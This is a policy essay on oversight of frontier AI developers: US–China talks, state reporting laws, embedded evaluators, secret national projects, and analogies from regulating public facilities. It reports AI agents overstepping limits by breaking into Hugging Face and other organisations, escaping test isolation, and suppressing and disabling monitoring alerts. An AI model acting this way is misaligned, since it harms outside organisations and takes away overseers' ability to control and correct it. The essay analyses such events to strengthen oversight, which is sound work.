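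The administration's June order to Anthropic showed that it can act quickly when it wants to. But it issued the order on national-security grounds, not to give researchers more time to find faults.

The US government's talks with China have gone further than its domestic policy. In September the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share good methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

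Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Xi also told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency, as reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The next day Trump announced that they would establish "joint guardrails", explaining that superintelligence "may be too super". This was a change in what he was willing to say, but he didn't specify what the guardrails would be or when negotiators would write them.

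The incident channel could be useful for safety. If an American AI system escaped and attacked Chinese computers, officials could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered the attack. Shared testing methods might help each country find faults in its own models. But neither measure limits what anyone trains. Bessent said the agreement on military decisions had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

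The competition continued during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, and the summit ended without a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. In the race model, the chip restrictions probably lengthen the American lead, which would allow more safety, but they may also increase enmity, which would allow less.

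The two governments have therefore begun to build some of the trust that Katzke and Futerman want, but without inspections to check whether the other side is showing restraint. Trump's change of tone in November suggests that the American position could move further. Another president might also fear losing control of AI more than defeat by China, and could then order a general pause, which no company can impose.

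The events of 2026 give little reason to expect that state control would automatically reduce racing. Companies sometimes stopped part of their work after incidents, while the government, which was in a better position to make everyone stop, preferred to stay ahead. If the government had been running OpenAI in September, the engineers who wanted to pause training might have needed permission from officials who considered falling behind the greater danger.

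## What outsiders can learn about private developers

The public knows about the incidents that led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause work in 2026 partly because both are private companies. The company that OpenAI's agents attacked could announce the break-in itself, and California's attorney general could demand information from OpenAI and then sue it. Defenders of private development count on this outside scrutiny. Some of it rests on legal duties, but much of it depends on what the companies choose to reveal.

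### The reporting laws

Three American states have passed reporting laws for frontier developers. The first was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) in 2025. New York followed in December 2025 with the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which late amendments brought closer to California's law (Gluck, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois did so in July 2026 with the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the state's House passed by 110 votes to none (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The European Union's AI Act imposes comparable duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe.

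| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | As in California | As in California | Providers of general-purpose models; stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| What the company publishes | A safety framework, and a transparency report with each new model | The same, with the framework "in detail" | The same, plus a summary and a redacted copy of a yearly audit | A summary of the training data |
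| What only officials see | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | As in California | As in California | Technical documentation and incident reports |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
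| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who handle the risk of serious incidents, and an anonymous internal channel | Nothing in the Act itself | As in California, with monthly updates to the person who reported | The EU's general whistleblower rules, since August 2026 |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
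| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits in January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the state laws apply to any developer whose models people can use in the states that passed them, which in effect means every major developer. Only a handful of models are above the computing threshold today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

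Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes how New York switched from computing power to revenue as its test for large developers, as in California. A company that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing would therefore escape most of the act's duties, even if it had built the strongest model in the world, though it would still have to report incidents.

The central document is the safety framework, in which a company explains how it decides that a model is dangerous and how it will respond. The states list the topics a framework must cover but let the company set the thresholds. They can penalize a large developer that breaks its own framework, which gives companies a reason to follow it but also gives their lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague. New York's demand for detail may reduce that vagueness.

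The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million, the minimum for a large developer. The European maximum for a company with $20 billion in revenue would be $600 million, or 3 percent. New York's original bill allowed $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, but the final text cut these to $1 million and $3 million.

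Only Illinois will require an outside audit every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes this requirement as having no equivalent in California or New York. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted versions of everything the company has published, though the company may forbid copying and restrict note-taking. The audit checks whether the company has complied with the law and with its own framework, so an auditor could accurately report full compliance with a weak framework.

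### What counts as an incident

The three states define a reportable "critical safety incident" in almost the same words. It covers four kinds of event:

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophe happens. The laws set the bar at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
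- A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The list is narrow. If Chinese spies copied the weights of the best American model, the developer could lose much of its lead, but it would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident unless somebody got hurt.

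No one has reported any injuries from the attack on Hugging Face, and no public estimate puts the damage anywhere near $1 billion, so it would probably count only under the clause on deception. OpenAI would have had to decide whether its agents had deceived the company and whether this had made a catastrophe materially more likely, and a lawyer could honestly argue either way. The best-known AI incident of 2026 may therefore have fallen outside the main reporting duty of the only American frontier AI law then in force.

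The states also leave out risks from any "lawful activity of the federal government". Their laws would therefore reveal little about a national project.

### Pre-emption and enforcement

IAPP reports that a White House executive order seeks to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. The order cannot cancel a state law, because only an act of Congress or a court ruling can do that, and Congress does not appear to have passed such an act. Illinois passed an AI law despite the order, with many Republican sponsors.

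New York and Illinois can also let a developer meet its state reporting duty by following a federal rule that is at least as strict, but Illinois would accept the federal rule only if it also required independent audits. For now, the federal rules for frontier models are voluntary.

The main enforcement action so far is California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on 16 November 2026. He accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans deceptive and unlawful business practices (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Both legal grounds are much older than SB 53. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and the testing environment was flawed (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*,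 2026).

No court has ruled on any of this. OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found.

### What companies reveal voluntarily

With most major releases, the leading companies publish a system card, a document that describes the tests they ran on a model and the problems they found. They did this before any law required it. California requires a transparency report that summarizes the risk assessments and their results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps taken under the framework. The state accepts a system card in place of the report, and a good card already contains more than the law requires, so the law mainly makes it harder for a company to stop publishing.

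Government specialists also test some models by agreement. In July 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two security flaws and at first thought attackers could not use them, so a quicker review would have passed the product as safe. After more work it built an attack that succeeded about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

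The companies that signed the White House Accord of September 2026 agreed to work with "independent auditors", who would assess whether AI systems work as intended, and to keep their tools from getting into other people's systems (Hindustan Times). The Accord has no legal force, so a company that hired an undemanding auditor would not be breaking any law, though it would embarrass itself if people found out.

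### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Amodei went further than the Accord by promising to bring evaluators into Anthropic. Altman matched the promise and spoke of "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems.

OpenAI had already tried something similar. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI safety, each sent one researcher to examine the software that monitors OpenAI's agents. The researchers could read internal code and documents and question some of the technical staff, though OpenAI had them accompanied on site and kept their devices on its premises. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions (The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*).

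Two people found this in three weeks, in a system that OpenAI relied on to catch misbehaviour, which is good evidence that outsiders can help. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public received only a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work had ended. OpenAI could redact the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

On 16 November OpenAI announced a larger programme with four organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training.

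Apollo's terms are the best documented. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo can see training data, code and intermediate versions of models, but only for the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI may also withhold material to protect security or intellectual property, or for technical reasons.

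Suppose an engineer at OpenAI tells an Apollo researcher over lunch that her manager ignored a warning about a model. If she is not on OpenAI's list of approved employees, Apollo must involve the company before continuing the conversation, so she will probably learn that her employer knows she was talking. Apollo can publish what she said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits the findings.

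OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but it can't ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to set it up and the four organisations are credible. But he says it clearly falls short of what Altman promised, and reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable. OpenAI presented the programme as part of its commitments under the Accord and did not mention Altman's promise.

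Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to OpenAI's employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages (WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI answered that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

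Some limits are reasonable, because an evaluator with full access could take valuable secrets to a rival. That risk seems a weaker justification for routing an employee's complaint through the company she is complaining about.

WXPR says outside evaluators have helped reveal what the companies are doing, and mentions a recent report on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up the development of new models. Facts like this matter most for judging how much time is left, and a company facing competition would much rather keep them private.

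### Rivals as testers

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal alignment tests on models the other had already released, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed so that testers could see how the models themselves behaved. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies published their results on 27 August.

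Anthropic found that o3 behaved about as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help simulated users with dangerous requests. It also found that nearly all the models, including its own, flattered users too readily. OpenAI found that the Claude models followed their developers' instructions well but were easier to talk out of their safety rules than o3 and o4-mini. In a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more and made more mistakes.

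Each company published some findings that favored its competitor, which makes the exercise more believable. But a company that designs tests while working on its own models may miss faults that those models don't have, or may train its models to pass the tests.

The exercise was also voluntary, and each company decided which of its models to share. All of those models were already on sale. OpenAI released GPT-5 three weeks before the results were published, so some of the results covered models it was already replacing. A rival could have detected a secret loyalty in an unreleased model only if the model's developer had agreed to share it.

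### How three incidents came to light

**The attack on Hugging Face.** OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and told the public the next day. The public therefore first learned of the break-in from the victim. OpenAI might have found the attack later by itself, but it did not do so in the week after the attack ended.

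OpenAI, METR and Redwood published reports on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. METR reported that some 1,200 agents, which were meant to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. This happened inside a company that, according to Bonta, had assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight.

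As part of California's investigation, Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI in October. His November complaint revealed that OpenAI had told the office about more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of agents during testing (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026)). These are the company's own reports, not confirmed attacks. The number would have been useful to everyone months earlier. Bonta obtained it because he had the power to demand answers, but he had a reason to ask only because Hugging Face had spoken up.

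After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the records of its own past tests. On 30 July, within nine days of the announcement, it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests it had set up wrongly. Anadolu Agency reported the disclosure the next day. The earliest breach was in April, so it had gone unreported for about three months before the search brought it to light.

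Anthropic's rival OpenAI prompted this disclosure without inspecting anything. OpenAI's embarrassment showed Anthropic what to look for, and Anthropic chose to publish what it found. It deserves some credit, because it could have kept quiet and hoped that the three organisations never worked out who had been there. In September it disclosed a fourth incident. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether other developers have searched their records as thoroughly.

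In June 2026 OpenAI's models got into non-public data on Australian government websites, according to California's complaint. The data involved Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this roughly two months later, in August, and told the Australian government in September.

OpenAI seems to have made this disclosure out of goodwill, and partly because of the scandal over Hugging Face, since it was by then reviewing its models' past activity and notifying affected organisations. The disclosure was slow compared with a 72-hour deadline like New York's, which, counted from when OpenAI learned of the access, would have made the report due by 3 September at the latest. But under the same narrow definition, OpenAI could probably have treated the access as not reportable, because nobody was hurt.

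No reporting law appears to have brought out the facts in any of the three cases, though a subpoena did help afterwards. This suggests that being able to question a company may be more useful than having a list of things it must report, at least while that list is as short as it is now.

### Models used only inside the company

In all three states, a company must publish a transparency report when it makes a model available to somebody else, so a model that only its own staff use needs no public report. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, the decision protected customers, but it also meant that OpenAI never had to publish a transparency report on a model that had failed in exactly the way alignment researchers worry about.

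Large developers must send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. In California the company can choose a different schedule if it is reasonable, while in New York and Illinois the state must agree to the change. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records laws, so academics and journalists cannot check them. If a company could train a model's successor and start using it within 60 days, a quarterly summary might describe a model the company had already replaced.

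EU rules do not reliably fill this gap. They mostly apply to models that a company offers on the European market, so a model used only in-house may not be covered.

Much of what people know about how AI companies use their own models internally comes from the companies themselves. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research that found more capable models harder to supervise. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing that research, which California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then quoted in his lawsuit. Other companies may have concluded that what they disclose can be used against them.

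### Relying on the company's word

The state laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. This deters lying but does little about questions that a company never investigated, since a developer that has not run a test cannot misreport the result. SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" of internal risk, but largely lets the company decide in its framework what those assessments should be.

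Wiblin lists some questions that Congress should make companies answer under oath. They include which models OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are training now, how much computing power they are using, and whether any company withheld safety test results because they were embarrassing. He also wants the full story of a swarm of AI agents that took over one of OpenAI's research clusters. Outsiders still lack these basic facts after a year of system cards, incident reports and lawsuits.

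Employees could supply some of this information. California and Illinois forbid developers to punish employees who warn officials or a superior about a specific and substantial danger, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the training software and notices that somebody has switched off an alarm might have to rely on general whistleblower law. The AI laws do not protect anyone who goes to the press. Wiblin thinks there may be enough support in Congress to override a veto of stronger whistleblower protection and compulsory incident reports, although he is not sure.

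### A report is not a repair

An official who receives an alarming report under SB 53 has few ways to act on it. California's Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, and it or the attorney general may pass them on. The law does not let the Office order a fix or stop a training run. New York's new office can write further reporting rules, which would give it more information.

Outside evaluators have the same difficulty. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had repaired all the flaws affecting the safeguards it uses, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs when they published their summary.

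The EU's AI Office has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand changes to a general-purpose model, restrict it, or have it withdrawn from the European market. It has little experience of using these powers on an American company, and a withdrawal would not stop the developer from using the model in its own country.

In California, a court would have to order any correction. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, which would total $200,000 per defendant if the court counted each of the 80 reported losses of control as one violation. The order would matter far more than the penalties, but OpenAI can contest it for years. In the meantime, a developer could discover a dangerous fault, report it truthfully and on time, and keep using the model.

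## Secrecy and self-regulation in state projects

Most of the ways outsiders learned about OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 would not work for a classified national project. The state reporting laws do not cover lawful federal activity, and employees who spoke to journalists could go to prison. The project's safety would depend on the few people allowed to know about it, and on whether the government enforced safety rules against itself.

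### Kokotajlo's case against secret training

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He now leads the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, and argued against secrecy in its 2025 piece *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*.

He guesses that three to nine months already pass between a company first having a new capability and telling the public, and he expects the delay to grow. He thinks the leaders of an AGI project will fear a public backlash, competitors who speed up and officials who might shut them down. Secrecy will also become easier, because AI systems will do much of the research and fewer people will need to know.

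In a secret state project, perhaps a few dozen people would be responsible for finding out whether the newest models were aligned. An equally small group of executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. The researchers might propose a redesign that would let them monitor the model's thinking. It would take months, produce a weaker model and might not work, and the current model might seem to behave well. People outside these two groups could not argue for the redesign because they would not know about the choice.

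Some faults lead an AI system to stop people from noticing and correcting them, while developers usually find the others eventually. Kokotajlo thinks hurried, largely automated development will probably produce a few of the first kind, and that even one could be catastrophic in a system with wide permissions. He thinks the most likely result is a misaligned superhuman system that a small group believes is aligned. His rough percentages for the possible outcomes add little to the reasoning, because they total 95 and don't match his own labels.

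If the system turned out to be aligned, the same few people would have enormous power. Kokotajlo does not assume they are villains. They might, for instance, fear prosecution for risks they had taken earlier and ask the AI how to avoid a trial.

More people would plausibly find more faults, but that depends on what they can see. Suppose 30 insiders each have a 2 percent chance of noticing a particular fault. If they work independently, the chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 percent. For 10,000 outside researchers who can only send the model questions, and who each have a 0.02 percent chance, the figure is 1 − 0.9998¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 percent. These numbers are invented, and the true gain would be smaller because real researchers share methods and blind spots. If the fault shows up only in the weights or the training data, the outsiders might add nothing.

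Kokotajlo's main scenario involves a private company, so his argument counts against secret companies as much as secret government projects. He expects the company's leaders to tell the president about the project to protect themselves. A president who first learned of it from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who had already agreed to keep it secret would be more likely to treat the whistleblower as a traitor. State control adds the threat of prosecution to a company's power to dismiss and sue an employee who leaks.

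### Whether openness helps rivals

Kokotajlo used to think openness was dangerous because it would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind because he now expects them to race as hard as they can anyway, and expects the Chinese government to find out regardless. He points out that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

In 1944, officials briefed a few congressional leaders on the Manhattan Project because they needed money, but most members voted for the funds without knowing what they were for. Meanwhile, Moscow was getting reports from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project. But Fuchs's information also saved Soviet scientists time, which suggests that some secrets are worth keeping.

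Kokotajlo therefore wants developers to keep their weights and code secret but publish how capable their best internal models are, along with a safety case that anyone could criticise. Employees could comment on the safety case in public without prior approval. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get closely monitored access to every model still in use inside the company. The same few people would still make the decisions, but they would hear from more critics first. He thinks publishing a safety case would give a foreign government little help in racing.

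Readers of the forum version of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* objected to the Soviet comparison. They argued that American companies probably don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on Los Alamos, so publishing results might help a domestic rival much more than it would help China. The rival would learn which lines of research were working and find it easier to raise money. One reply was that people in the industry, including investors, already know most of this. Another was that requiring all companies to publish would have different effects from one company choosing to, and that the important question is whether companies spend more on safety when their domestic rivals are further behind.

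A merged national project would have one less reason for secrecy, because it would have no domestic rivals who could benefit from its disclosures. It would probably still be more secretive, since its officials would worry most about what an adversary might learn. Another reader doubted that publicity would spread power, because a government that learned how strong the system was might seize it. Under state control, the government already has the system, and voters and Congress could at least learn from publicity what it has.

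### Checks that survive classification

A classified programme still has overseers. American law provides several kinds, and all of them have worked at times.

Inspectors general are auditors inside government departments who report both to the head of the department and to Congress. They usually have clearances and can demand documents. But the Secretary of Defense can stop an investigation by his department's inspector general on national-security grounds, as long as he explains the decision to Congress. The president can also dismiss inspectors general. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that he had broken the law, but she did not reinstate them. This precedent could discourage an inspector general from telling an AGI project to stop.

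Congress's two intelligence committees have more independence, because the president cannot dismiss their members. But they depend on the agencies for information and often cannot ask anyone else what it means. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, attended a briefing on the National Security Agency's secret wiretapping. He wrote to the vice president afterwards that he could not evaluate the programme, because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff. The public learned of the wiretapping from *The New York Times* in December 2005, about four years after it had begun. A senator briefed on the alignment of a new model would probably find it even harder to evaluate, since the experts themselves might disagree.

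The same committee did much better when it had staff and time. It read millions of pages of Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) records to investigate the agency's secret detention programme, and published a long summary in December 2014. But President Obama had ended the programme almost six years earlier. During the investigation, CIA employees searched computers that the committee's staff were using.

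A project could also give outside scientists security clearances so that they can check its work. The nuclear weapons programme does something like this when experts from Los Alamos and Livermore review each other's warheads, which is possible only because there are two laboratories. But reviewers keep their access only as long as the government allows it. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war and later opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The official grounds were his character and his associations with communists, but his advice on the bomb was also part of the case against him. Other advisers almost certainly noticed this. American courts have since been very reluctant to question the government's reasons for refusing a clearance.

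The last check is the employee who reports a danger. Since 1998 intelligence employees have had a legal way to take an "urgent concern" to Congress through an inspector general. In August 2019 one of them used it to complain about President Trump's telephone call with the president of Ukraine. The inspector general found the complaint urgent and credible, but the acting director of national intelligence held it back after the Justice Department advised that it did not qualify. Congress received it about six weeks after the employee filed it, and only because the inspector general had told the committees that it existed. Six weeks could be a long time in an AGI project. An employee who gives up on the official route and passes classified documents to a newspaper can face charges under the Espionage Act, and cannot argue in an American court that the disclosure served the public.

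These checks mostly catch abuses that an ordinary official can recognise, such as torture, fraud or illegal surveillance. An inspector who reads that staff have switched off an alarm knows that something is wrong, but she may not know whether an ambiguous test result means that a model is deceiving its developers. A national project would therefore need overseers with security clearances who understood alignment, but it would probably want to employ most of those people itself.

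### Public and private plants under the same laws

Overseers with full access still have to be willing to act. The political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal doubted in 1977 that governments would regulate themselves, concluding that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible". Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, tested this by comparing public and private facilities under the same American environmental laws.

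Their theory is that incentives lead public bodies to break rules more often than private companies, and lead regulators to punish them less. A city that needs a new water filter has to persuade politicians to raise water bills, while a private company can usually pass on the cost through a routine pricing process. If the city breaks the rules instead, a fine falls on the public the regulator is trying to protect, and the regulator cannot realistically close the only waterworks in town. A public agency may also have powerful allies. After the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity and development agency, lost a series of legal fights over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam, Congress gave it an exemption.

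Konisky and Teodoro examined 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned about 11 percent of the plants and 18 percent of the hospitals. They also examined 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013, of which governments owned about 89 percent. They used regressions to estimate the difference associated with public ownership, holding constant other measured factors including local income and unemployment, the state and year, earlier violations, and the size of a pollution source or the population a utility served.

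| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking any Clean Air Act rule in a given year | 1 percentage point more likely, or 9 percent above the average | Yes |
| Being a "high-priority violator" of the Clean Air Act | 1 percentage point more likely, or 20 percent above the average | Yes |
| Health violations by water utilities | 0.02 more a year, or 14 percent above the average | Yes |
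| Monitoring and reporting violations by water utilities | 0.18 more a year, or 29 percent above the average | Yes |
| Any punishment after a Clean Air Act violation | About 1 percent less likely | No |
| A financial penalty after a Clean Air Act violation | About 20 percent less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a drinking-water violation | 3 percent less likely | No |

The first row means about one additional violator a year for every hundred plants and hospitals. The difference between public and private plants is real, but it is one of degree. The largest gap is in monitoring and reporting by water utilities. This gap is probably the most relevant to AI safety, because outsiders depend on those reports. It is also harder to blame on bad luck. A utility may exceed a contaminant limit because its river is dirty, but a missed test is usually the fault of its managers.

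The evidence on punishment is weaker, since only the result for financial penalties is statistically significant. Konisky and Teodoro reply that their data cover nearly every regulated facility of these kinds, so the differences are not an accident of sampling. This coverage helps to describe these facilities, but it is weaker evidence that the pattern would hold elsewhere. When they included all large facilities under the Clean Air Act, public ownership no longer had a significant effect on compliance.

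Ownership is also not random. Public hospitals and utilities may serve places that private companies avoid, and county income data capture this only partly. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), a summary of the research, says privatization "could be a solution", but so could stronger incentives and more help for public agencies.

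Davies and Probst, in *Regulating Government*, found a similar pattern in water pollution. Public bodies were more likely than private ones to violate the Clean Water Act, and made up two-thirds of the major facilities in significant breach. But Davies and Probst warn that poor data make it hard to compare the two sectors.

### What the reactor sales tested

Nuclear power seems a closer parallel, because an accident could be catastrophic. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, price-regulated utilities sold about half of America's commercial reactors to independent companies, which had to compete in electricity markets. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

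Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved after the sales. She used difference-in-differences, which compares the change at the reactors that utilities sold with the change over the same period at those they kept. If unsafe events fell by 30 percent at the first group and by 20 percent at the second, the estimated effect of the sales would be only the additional fall. This excludes improvements that happened everywhere, such as better national training. The estimate would still be misleading if safety had been changing differently in the two groups for some other reason.

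The measures were fires, unplanned power changes that showed a malfunction, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and workers' exposure to radiation. All four improved, although Hausman (2014) calls the estimates "noisy" in her summary for a London School of Economics blog, because unsafe events are rare. Her explanation is that a reactor is cheap to run once built, so an owner that sells power at market prices loses a lot of money whenever a fault forces a shutdown. Utilities had less to lose, because regulators set their prices to cover their costs.

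The finding has since become less certain. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods for one measure, unplanned emergency shutdowns. The effect became much smaller, and it was no longer significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded in a *Comment* (2019). On this measure, it is safer to conclude only that the sales did not make the reactors noticeably less safe, which still counts against the critics' fears.

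But the sales mainly changed how a reactor's owner earned its money, so this was mostly not a comparison of state and private ownership. *Electricity market deregulation and environmental regulation* (2019) defines the transactions as sales by investor-owned utilities, so most of the sellers were already private. A few were not, such as the New York Power Authority, a state agency that sold two reactors to the company Entergy in 2000. Benson's *Unbundling the Atom* (2019) reports that the unsold reactors belonged to a mixture of private and public utilities.

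Benson studied reactors around the world and found that reliability improved greatly after market reforms in the United States and Canada, but little or not at all elsewhere. France's reactors, run by a national monopoly, were once more reliable than America's, and some researchers credited the monopoly with spreading lessons between sites. From 2009 to 2018, however, American reactors were available 92 percent of the time and French ones 73 percent. In India, some states moved their coal plants into separate companies that the state still owned, and unplanned breakdowns fell by a quarter. These results suggest that managers' incentives can change without a change of owner, and that a change of owner may do little by itself, although they concern reliability rather than safety.

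Hausman's caveats matter most for AGI. She could not measure the risk of a catastrophe, only smaller events that are probably correlated with it. She also thinks the result depends on a strong regulator that can close an unsafe plant, since an owner cannot pay for all the damage a major accident would cause. Without such a regulator, a fault that does not interrupt production costs the owner little. An AI company that finds a worrying result in a profitable model is in roughly the same position, because no American agency can routinely order it to stop using the model.

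### Hanford and Rocky Flats

The American nuclear weapons complex is a good test of how a government polices its own secret work. The Atomic Energy Commission took over the Manhattan Project's plants in 1947. From 1954 it had to both promote and regulate civilian nuclear power while continuing to make weapons. Congress split up the commission in 1974 to separate promotion from regulation. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over civilian reactor safety. The weapons plants went to what soon became the Energy Department, which continued to write and enforce most of its own safety rules.

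Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium for weapons from 1944 to 1987. In December 1949 its operators deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine into the air, apparently to practise detecting Soviet plutonium plants. That was several hundred times as much as escaped in the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Nobody warned the people living downwind. They found out in 1986, when pressure from residents and journalists led the Energy Department to release thousands of pages of documents. Hanford's underground tanks still hold about 56 million gallons of radioactive waste, and many of them have leaked. Davies and Probst call the department's nuclear sites the country's worst hazardous-waste problems.

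The Rocky Flats plant, near Denver, made plutonium cores for nuclear bombs and had serious fires in 1957 and 1969. On 6 June 1989, agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided it to look for evidence of illegal waste disposal. They got in by pretending to be there to discuss a terrorist threat. Rockwell, which ran the plant, pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992 and paid $18.5 million, but prosecutors charged nobody at the Energy Department. The raid shows that one part of a government can investigate another, although it took place 37 years after the plant opened.

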